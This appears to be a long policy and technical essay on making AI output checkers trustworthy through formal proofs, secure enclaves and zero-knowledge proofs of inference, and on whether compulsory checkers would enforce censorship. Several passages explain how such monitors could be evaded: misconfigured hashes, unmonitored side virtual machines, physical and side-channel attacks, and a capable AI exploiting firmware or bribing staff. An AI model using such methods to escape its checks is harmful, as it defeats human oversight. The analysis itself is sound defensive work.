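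When the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, the model found all 21 bugs by trying to write informal proofs that the code obeyed the rule. When it had to infer the rule from the code, it found 8 with the same method. An ordinary review of the code by an AI agent found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of a specification, because by supplying the exact rule that was broken, the researchers also told the model where to look. A programmer who writes a specification in advance doesn't know which of its rules will matter.

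AI models are also getting better at inferring the rules. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs unfamiliar to every model, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found 1, and Mythos 5.2 found 5.

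Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, offer the best evidence that specifications may become easy to produce too. They asked Claude to write formal specifications for the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming, and judged 98.8 per cent of them arguably valid. The benchmark's own test, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3 per cent. Part of the gap may come from English descriptions that have more than one reasonable reading, as the hospital's rule does.

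Benchmark problems come with a short description and a reference answer. Specialists who work without them still find that the hardest part is writing the definitions people have to trust. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify its own protocols and found a real error in 30 pages of mathematics. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that these definitions were harder to write than the proofs. DeepMind's researchers reached the same conclusion about Signal. One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, warns against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to sitting an exam one has written oneself.

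Dickson was therefore largely right that proofs would become easy to produce first, although AI now helps with software specifications more than he might have expected. People who specify software can also consult the code, its documentation and its users, but much of the data needed for a rule about harmless DNA does not exist yet.

When proofs take little work, it becomes much more practical to prove that the checker itself is correct, because the checker is software. The same applies to the framework around an AI agent and to the verified firewalls that ARIA now hopes to see. A program that compares DNA sequences with an approved list is much simpler than Signal's encryption, so a team with good AI tools could plausibly prove it correct down to the processor's instructions within weeks.

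## How far secure hardware can be trusted

Even a checker proved correct gives no protection if the machine's owner can secretly replace it. Remote attestation should reveal the swap, but its reliability depends on the hardware and on who is trying to cheat.

### What the signature depends on

A user can rely on an attested checker only if all of these hold:

- The maker's root key is still secret. The maker uses it to certify a separate key inside each chip, and the chip's key signs the attestations.
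- The factory built the chip as its designers intended, without faults or back doors.
- The firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and manages its enclaves, has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.
- Nobody with physical access has interfered with the machine.
- The signed hash covers everything that affects the checker's behaviour.

The hash must cover any settings that affect the checker's decisions, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a checker blocks text whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, which it reads from a settings file at startup. If the hash leaves out that file, the operator can set the limit to 100 per cent, and the checker will approve everything while its records remain valid. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that gaps of this kind may be the most likely failure, and notes that an audit of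 WhatsApp's enclave-based AI design heavily emphasised them.

Gloria Z wrote the post as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share its views. She is hopeful about enclaves but considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. Outsiders can rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes, but they can't do the same with a chip. They have to trust what Intel, AMD or Nvidia says about how the chip works, how it was made and who has had access to the root key. Anyone who can use that key could sign a valid attestation for any program without having the chip.

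Some chip designs are now open to inspection, and a few have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks, but outsiders still can't see what happens in the factories. A verifier could also require signatures from several makers' chips. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers from one country would probably be unacceptable under an international treaty.

### Attacks that the makers exclude

Chip makers publish threat models, which state the attacks a product should withstand. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 graphics processor puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated current enclaves. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed these products to resist such attacks.

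That position is reasonable for the makers' usual customer, who rents a computer from a cloud company and worries about a dishonest employee. The company has its own reasons to stop that employee, and can use cameras and locked cages. But a compulsory checker may have to restrain the company itself, or a government, and whoever owns the building controls physical access to the hardware. Gloria Z considers physical attacks relatively easy for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty.

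The exclusion of physical attacks matters less against a very capable AI, which acts through software, unless it can persuade or pay somebody at the data centre. It would look for flaws in the firmware or for side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing, that reveal a program's secrets. Makers can often patch these weaknesses once they know about them, but AI models are getting better at finding flaws that people have missed. When a patch comes out, a verifier should immediately stop trusting machines that still run the old version.

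Many known weaknesses let an attacker read data but not change the program. Reading a user's conversation doesn't alter the checker's verdict on it, but an attacker who reads the chip's signing key can forge records for a checker that never ran. A checker therefore depends on that key staying secret, even when its own code and weights are public.

Denial of service is less of a danger. An operator can always cut the power, but if a DNA synthesiser runs only with a signed record, a power cut just stops it from working.

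RAND's publications give different impressions of how well enclaves resist physical attack. Its short guide repeats, without comment, a digital-asset company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is hard to reconcile with the enclave makers' threat models. RAND's longer report, on protecting AI models from theft, is more careful. As summarised in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it strongly recommends confidential computing, which means running programs in attested enclaves, for models that need protection from state-sponsored groups or the most capable nations. Its conditions are that the enclave is protected against physical attacks, that its encryption key originates and stays inside it, and that auditors have examined and signed its code. Current products don't clearly meet the condition on physical attacks. The advice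 also concerns stolen weights, whereas a checker has to keep working correctly on a machine whose owner may be hostile.

### Large models in enclaves

Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil use this approach for private AI services.

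Large models also need graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. In one, the graphics processor has its own enclave, as the H100 does, and decrypts the data internally. In the other, an ordinary graphics processor connects to the main processor's enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave connections between graphics processors out of scope, although the largest models need many processors.

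The performance overhead of secure enclaves is now modest, and lower than Jin and colleagues or Schnabl and colleagues found in enclaves without a graphics processor. In 2025, Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the H100's throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that a model's owner, its user and the cloud company may not trust one another. As in Mithril Security's prototype, an enclave can use the weights only after its attestation matches the approved software. The owner and the user can audit where their data goes inside the enclave. The cloud company should restrict its staff's access to the administration tools, because someone who can't read an enclave may still be able to copy it, shut it down or change its security policy. For dangerous models, the owner might keep the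 weights in enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. Anthropic called the accompanying scheme "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation".

Verifying one protected virtual machine does not show an auditor what else the computer is running. The operator can start another virtual machine beside it without a checker, which Gloria Z calls a "gaping hole". Suppose a data centre has 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator diverts 1 per cent of them. Together, those 100 processors perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. In about 116 days they would perform a total of 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

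The operator would probably hide the diversion by exaggerating the work in his approved records. An auditor could pick records at random and repeat the computations. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling can't find work that the operator never recorded, so the auditor would also need to measure power use and network traffic.

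### Proving the enclave's own software correct

Verifying the software that controls the enclaves reduces the amount of trust they require. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture relies on a small program that creates protected virtual machines and prevents the rest of the computer from accessing their memory. In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm published a proof, checked in Rocq (then called Coq), that an early version of this program protects the secrecy and integrity of those machines.

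The standard formal definition of secrecy compares two computers that are identical except for the secret data in an enclave. The data is secret if an operator who does exactly the same things to both computers observes the same results at every step, because his observations then can't depend on the data. A proof of integrity has to show that nothing the operator does changes the enclave's contents, except through channels that the enclave itself has opened.

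Such a proof covers every sequence of commands the operator could send, so it deals with much of the worry about firmware. However, it holds only if the chip matches its formal description, and if that description leaves out timing, the proof doesn't rule out timing leaks. The maker also has the root key, and anyone with physical access can still tamper with the chip.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

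The more radical option is to do without trusted hardware and use zero-knowledge proofs instead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes these as methods by which one party proves to another that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself. For inference, which means running a trained model, the statement is that the model with a certain published fingerprint produced reply *y* from prompt *x*.

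1. The provider turns the model into an exact function on whole numbers. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds as it goes, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A proof needs a single right answer.
2. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, which prevents it from swapping the weights later.
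3. It runs the model on *x* and keeps every intermediate number.
4. Each step of the calculation becomes an equation. If a unit has weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4, its output *z* must satisfy *z* − (3 × 5 − 2 × 4) = 0. The correct output is 7, and a claim of 8 leaves an error of 1.
5. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers. A hash of this commitment then determines a random-looking number *r*, so the provider can't choose its numbers to suit *r*.
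6. The proof shows that the equations hold when *r* combines them into one.
7. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint, *x* and *y*.

To see how one equation can replace a trillion, call the errors *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ. All of them should be zero. In a simplified version, the test is whether

*e*₁ + *e*₂*r* + *e*₃*r*² + … + *e*ₙ*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, the left side is a polynomial in *r* of degree at most *n* − 1, so at most *n* − 1 values of *r* make it zero. With a trillion equations and *r* drawn from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, the chance of missing an error is below one in 10²⁵. The user doesn't calculate this long sum, because similar random tests let him confirm it from a few values tied to the provider's commitment. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider masks those values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

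Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a false equation can look true in fast proof systems, because their arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 7, for example, 8 counts as 1. His system wraps at about two billion, and he proves limits on every number so that none of the equations can go wrong in this way.

### FlashProve and Sable

In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and several universities and companies presented FlashProve, a working system of this kind. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

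- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes.
- Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics processor.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and then serves about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

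This is a large improvement. In June 2026, Gloria Z still described such proofs as several orders of magnitude slower than normal inference. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. That is about 5,700 times as long as FlashProve took, though the hardware may have differed.

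FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and only works with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It covers a whole-number version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial chatbots usually pick with some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model at every position. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts. If the positions were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. FlashProve also offers a looser test that accepts some deviations, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was generated.

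These limits matter less for a checking model than for a chatbot, because a checking model can output its verdict in one token, without randomness, and FlashProve proves exactly one token by default. But the text being checked, the user's question and the checker's instructions would all have to fit into 1,024 tokens. The checker's developers would also have to measure the error rate of its whole-number version, because that version's verdicts may differ from the original's.

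The extra computing power would not rule out proofs for important decisions either. If a check uses 1 per cent as much computing power as the main model, and proving it takes 72 to 94 times as much as running it, the proof adds roughly 72 to 94 per cent to the total. Delay is a bigger problem. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests together, so a batch of full-length requests takes nearly four minutes, which is far too slow for a self-driving car.

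The verifier program is part of the trusted base. The FlashProve team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, meaning a false statement has almost no chance of passing, and that it hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier and proved in Lean that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast C++ verifier meant for daily use has no such proof, though it agreed with the slow one on every test. The team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A bug in the program that produces the proofs can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights. The time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights, and this version doesn't prevent that.

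Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies, including random choices and the point where the reply ends, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. On one workstation graphics processor, it proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's own software. Because of that baseline, the ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

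Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. That rules Sable out for most commercial models but not for an open checking model such as Llama Guard 3, whose weights are already public.

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. A user who gets a checker's fingerprint from someone they trust could then confirm that the checker is the version researchers tested. FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

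### When mathematics can replace the enclave

A zero-knowledge proof works best when the person who wants assurance can check the proof on their own computer. For example, a hospital could refuse any AI advice without a proof that an approved model had checked the advice. The hospital would then not have to trust the provider's chips or staff.

A compulsory checker on a DNA synthesiser is harder to secure, because the owner may be the person it has to stop. The synthesiser must verify the proof before it makes anything, but its owner might replace or bypass the verifier. So the machine still needs a part that the owner can't alter. That part could be much simpler than an enclave for a large AI model, since it only has to run a small verifier, but it would need protection from physical attack.

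Enclaves are good enough for many commercial uses, where the operator wants to save money and has a reputation to lose. They provide weak evidence when a state controls the building and could pressure the chip maker. Proofs of inference provide much stronger evidence about the computation itself.

| | Enclave attestation | Zero-knowledge proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Approved software started in a genuine enclave; the signed record can link it to one answer | The model with this fingerprint produced these tokens from this input |
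| What it assumes | Secret root and chip keys, a sound chip and firmware, a complete hash, no physical interference | Sound cryptography, a correct verifier, a fingerprint from a trusted source |
| What it costs | 4–8% of throughput on an H100; 25–38% more time in Jin and colleagues' prototype | 72–94 times the graphics-processor time in FlashProve, plus a 19-megabyte proof and about 20 seconds to check it |
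| Can the operator read the user's text? | No, if the enclave holds and the software keeps the text inside | Yes |
| Does it show that the verdict was right? | No | No |

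## Whether a checker would enforce safety rules or official views

Even if the hardware works and nobody steals the keys, people can still object to the rules a checker enforces, because it can block outputs that are merely unwelcome as well as unsafe ones.

Howard warns that anyone who controls a secret model that gives people most of their information can "censor whatever you please". The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article, accuses AI companies of building progressive politics into their products. It calls "safety" a "smokescreen for political censorship" and questions the companies' promise of harmless AI, asking "Harmless to whom?" The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, similarly expects that President Trump's order requiring the US government to buy only "truth-seeking" AI will promote censorship,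 because companies must satisfy an agency's own definition of truth-seeking.

The Dossier expects a future progressive administration to widen the meaning of "harmful content", while the Brennan Center objects to what the Trump administration has already ordered. But both point out that if a rule requires "harmless" or "truthful" answers, somebody has to decide what those words mean.

### Three kinds of rule

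How much a proof can settle depends on what the rule is about. Let *y* be an AI's output.

| Rule | Formal version | What a proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above the limit | amount(*y*) ≤ *L* | The payment is within the limit |
| No injury | The chance of injury from *y*, according to world model *m*, is at most *p* | The risk is acceptable if *m* is right |
| No misinformation | *J*(*y*) = "acceptable", where *J* is a list or model that somebody supplied | *J* accepts the output |

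The payment rule concerns a fact about the machine's state. The amount appears in the payment order, so the checker has everything it needs.

The injury rule concerns a predicted outcome, so the proof is only as reliable as the world model, as the insulin example showed. People also have to agree on what counts as an injury. But if patients keep getting hurt, doctors have evidence that the model is wrong.

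The misinformation rule requires a judgement of truth or value. A proof can show that *J* accepted the output, but not that *J* was right. If someone reversed all of *J*'s verdicts, the checker could still prove compliance. Suppose a statistics office reports unemployment of 5.0 per cent and revises the figure to 5.6 per cent six months later. A checker that requires agreement with the latest official figure would spend those six months blocking an economist's correct estimate of 5.6 per cent.

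Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as something people may want to specify, and recognise that a rule against lying raises difficulties similar to those of a rule against harmful advice. One way to avoid an official list of truths would be to forbid the AI to state anything it believes to be false, since the rule would then concern the AI's internal state instead of the world. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that beliefs are difficult to extract reliably from a black-box model, and an AI that followed the rule could still be mistaken.

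An exact rule can also enforce an opinion. The rule "No text containing a phrase on list *L*" is as precise as a payment limit, and a small program can apply it perfectly. If *L* contains the names of banned opposition parties, the program will block every text that names them. Crude censorship is much easier to formalise than a ban on harm, so insisting on formal rules does not by itself protect free speech.

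### One checker with two rule files

Suppose two countries run the same checker in genuine secure enclaves, and it compares each answer with a file of forbidden content. The first country's file lists recipes for nerve agents. The second country's file has the same entries and also forbids any mention of a bribery inquiry into the finance minister.

| | With File A | With File B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program | *m* | *m* |
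| Hash of the rule file | *h*<sub>A</sub> | *h*<sub>B</sub> |
| Answer containing a nerve-agent recipe | Blocked | Blocked |
| Answer about the bribery inquiry | Released with a valid record | Blocked |
| Answer about the weather | Released with a valid record | Released with a valid record |

Each record for the weather answer correctly shows that the unaltered program applied the named file and found nothing forbidden. The signed statement includes the file's hash, so users can see that the files differ, but they have to read the files to find out how.

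The hardware in Jin and colleagues' design signs a record only when the checker accepts an answer, so someone whose question about the minister is blocked under File B gets no signed evidence of the refusal. The enclave could also sign refusals and include the number of the rule it applied. A blocked user could then show the signed refusal to a journalist or a court, provided the operator had to hand it over.

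### China's rules

China already requires AI services offered to the public to conform to official views. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, as well as false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. It also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. The article therefore combines rules that many countries would call safety rules with rules that protect the governing system from criticism.

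The measures apply to anyone who provides generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

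A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, the first group of which concerns violations of core socialist values. The provider draws questions from its own question banks and must meet these thresholds:

- On at least 1,000 questions covering the risks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95 per cent.
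- On at least 300 questions that the model should answer, it must refuse no more than 5 per cent. These include questions about China's political system and history.

The last test stops a provider from passing by refusing to discuss politics at all. The document also requires a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach and came into effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but it is the benchmark for the assessments that the measures require of providers.

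These thresholds allow some failures, which a user could find by rewording a question many times. A sound output checker could rule out failures involving banned keywords, but not those that depend on an answer's meaning, because nobody can prove that a checking model recognises every criticism of the government.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US rules apply to what the government buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

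- *Truth-seeking*: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: the model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

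One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when it drew them. That was a factual error, and people of any politics could object to it. But the order's definition of DEI also covers incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A social scientist who thinks the evidence supports one of these concepts could reasonably argue that the first principle requires a model to mention it, while an official could call the same answer dogma. The order contains no rule for resolving such a conflict, so the outcome depends largely on the agency's judgement.

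In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance to agencies titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued a letter on the principles that May. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practical. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

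The guidance sets no pass mark. Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech praising each of two parties and compare the two. This test is sensible when both requests deserve the same treatment, but it works badly for factual claims, because a model that defends a true claim and its false opposite equally well is neutral but not truth-seeking. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

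The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent 2026 trying to write the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), by the law firm Venable, describes the first two drafts. The March draft called for "commercial efforts" to comply and named DEI as a dogma. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI, but forbade contractors to intentionally embed ideological judgements through training data, system prompts or other settings. It also removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure compliance. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* calls this the one area where the June draft was stricter. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the draft's critics, according to Will's *Revised GSA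 AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

GSA issued the final, looser clause on 28 September, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it came into force on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, and generally not when a contractor uses one only for its own office work. The main duty, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, is to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause no longer bans embedding ideological judgements, but the government may still test the model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time.

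Reactions to the final clause were mixed. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the changes as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. The executive order remains in force, and the clause still lets the government request documents and testing methods related to its principles.

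| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their vendors |
| Required content | Core socialist values, and avoidance of 31 listed risks | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality; in GSA's clause, reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing | Question banks with numerical thresholds | Vendor documents, plus tests that agencies may request or run |
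| Main sanction | Orders to correct the service, and suspension in serious cases | Loss of the contract and some of the cost of removing the model |
| Position in late 2026 | Measures and national standard in force | Order, budget-office guidance and GSA clause in force |

The Chinese rules reach much further, because a company that breaks them can lose its right to serve the public. An American company can ignore the order and still sell to everyone except the federal government. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". It could still affect the models other customers get if a developer found it cheaper to train one model for everyone. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that on the day he signed the order, Trump also encouraged all American companies to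 reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

Neither country requires a secure enclave or a formal proof. Governments can write rules about opinions without a verified checker, but such a checker would make the rules harder to evade. Both countries' rules already cover safety and ideology together, so it is reasonable to expect pressure to add political requirements to a compulsory checker.

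### What language models refuse to discuss

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured some of the effects of political restrictions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus in 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent.

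The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but refusal rates alone don't show what caused it. A developer may have trained the model to refuse, or the model may have learned from a censored internet. The results also provide little evidence about The Dossier's complaint, which concerns American disputes over subjects such as voter identification and gender. The Dossier invites readers to try prompts on these subjects themselves but gives no refusal rates.

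Counting refusals also misses answers that leave something out. Sander Noels and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard" censorship, such as outright refusal, from "soft" censorship, in which a model answers but omits or plays down facts. They asked models from several countries about political figures and found signs of censorship across regions, often suited to the provider's domestic audience. An output checker that only blocks answers would produce hard censorship, which is easier to detect, but it would not reveal a slant that the main model acquired in training.

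### Limiting what the rules may cover

The most direct protection is to make only rules about the machine's state compulsory. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Omohundro expects the first rules in equipment such as DNA synthesisers to be machine-checkable versions of existing human regulations.

A keyword list is also an exact rule, so the restriction would have to exclude rules about the content of speech. A compulsory checker could then limit payments, data transfers and commands to physical machines, but not the text an AI shows a person. This would protect political argument, but it would also let a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent. An exception for weapon recipes would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which chemistry explanations count as recipes. The restriction would also exclude rules about predicted injuries, unless experts first turned those rules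 into lists or numerical limits.

A second safeguard is to publish the rules and the blocked cases. Anyone could then find the entry about the finance minister in File B. But publishing every forbidden recipe would help poisoners, and publishing blocked conversations would expose users' private questions. Independent reviewers could examine a confidential sample instead. Suppose a checker blocks 10,000 answers a day, of which 20 are political. Reviewers who read 100 of the blocked answers each day, chosen at random, would have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one political case within 30 days. They would also have to recognise it and be free to report it, and the government that added the rule might not allow them to.

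Competing checkers are better suited to disagreements about truth than to weapons. A reader who distrusts one checker's view of a historical dispute can use another, and a newspaper can compare them. But if the law requires every checker to include the same political list, switching checkers helps little. Competition also lets people choose a checker that confirms what they already believe, so it can prevent a single official view without making anyone better informed.

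A right of appeal would help people whose answers a checker blocked by mistake. The Chinese measures require providers to handle complaints, and the American order gives vendors a reasonable period to correct a breach. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. An appeal is useful only if the user knows about the block, the judge is independent of whoever wrote the rule, and the decision comes in time. A voter seeking election information, for example, would need the decision before the vote. Even an independent judge may have to uphold a bad rule if the checker applied it correctly.

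### Who should set the standard

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation. They mention that this could take the form of a societal risk curve, which states how often society will accept accidents of each size. In an invented example, a country might accept an accident that kills at least ten people once every 1,000 years and one that kills at least 1,000 people once every million years. Citizens can debate these numbers, and engineers can then try to prove that a system meets them.

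This works for the injury rule because the acceptable level of risk is a public choice. But a vote can't establish whether a claim is true, such as whether the finance minister took a bribe, and a majority may want to silence a minority whose claim is correct. Deliberation could still settle who should judge disputed claims, or whether any compulsory rule should cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues concentrate on the technical problem and don't propose a way to reach agreement. Omohundro accepts that "different societies will choose different values", so a worldwide checker would need either very few common rules or different files in different countries.

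Supporters of published rules can reply that AI companies already enforce somebody's views, but less visibly. The Dossier complains that nobody voted on the constitution Anthropic uses to train its models, and warns that companies will change what their models may say through thousands of small adjustments the public never sees. An attested checker with a public rule file would at least expose changes to that file, though not views the developer had trained into the main model, because it checks only the model's answers.

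Being able to read a rule also doesn't make it fair. If every powerful computer had to apply File B, a user could read the entry about the minister but couldn't lawfully avoid it.
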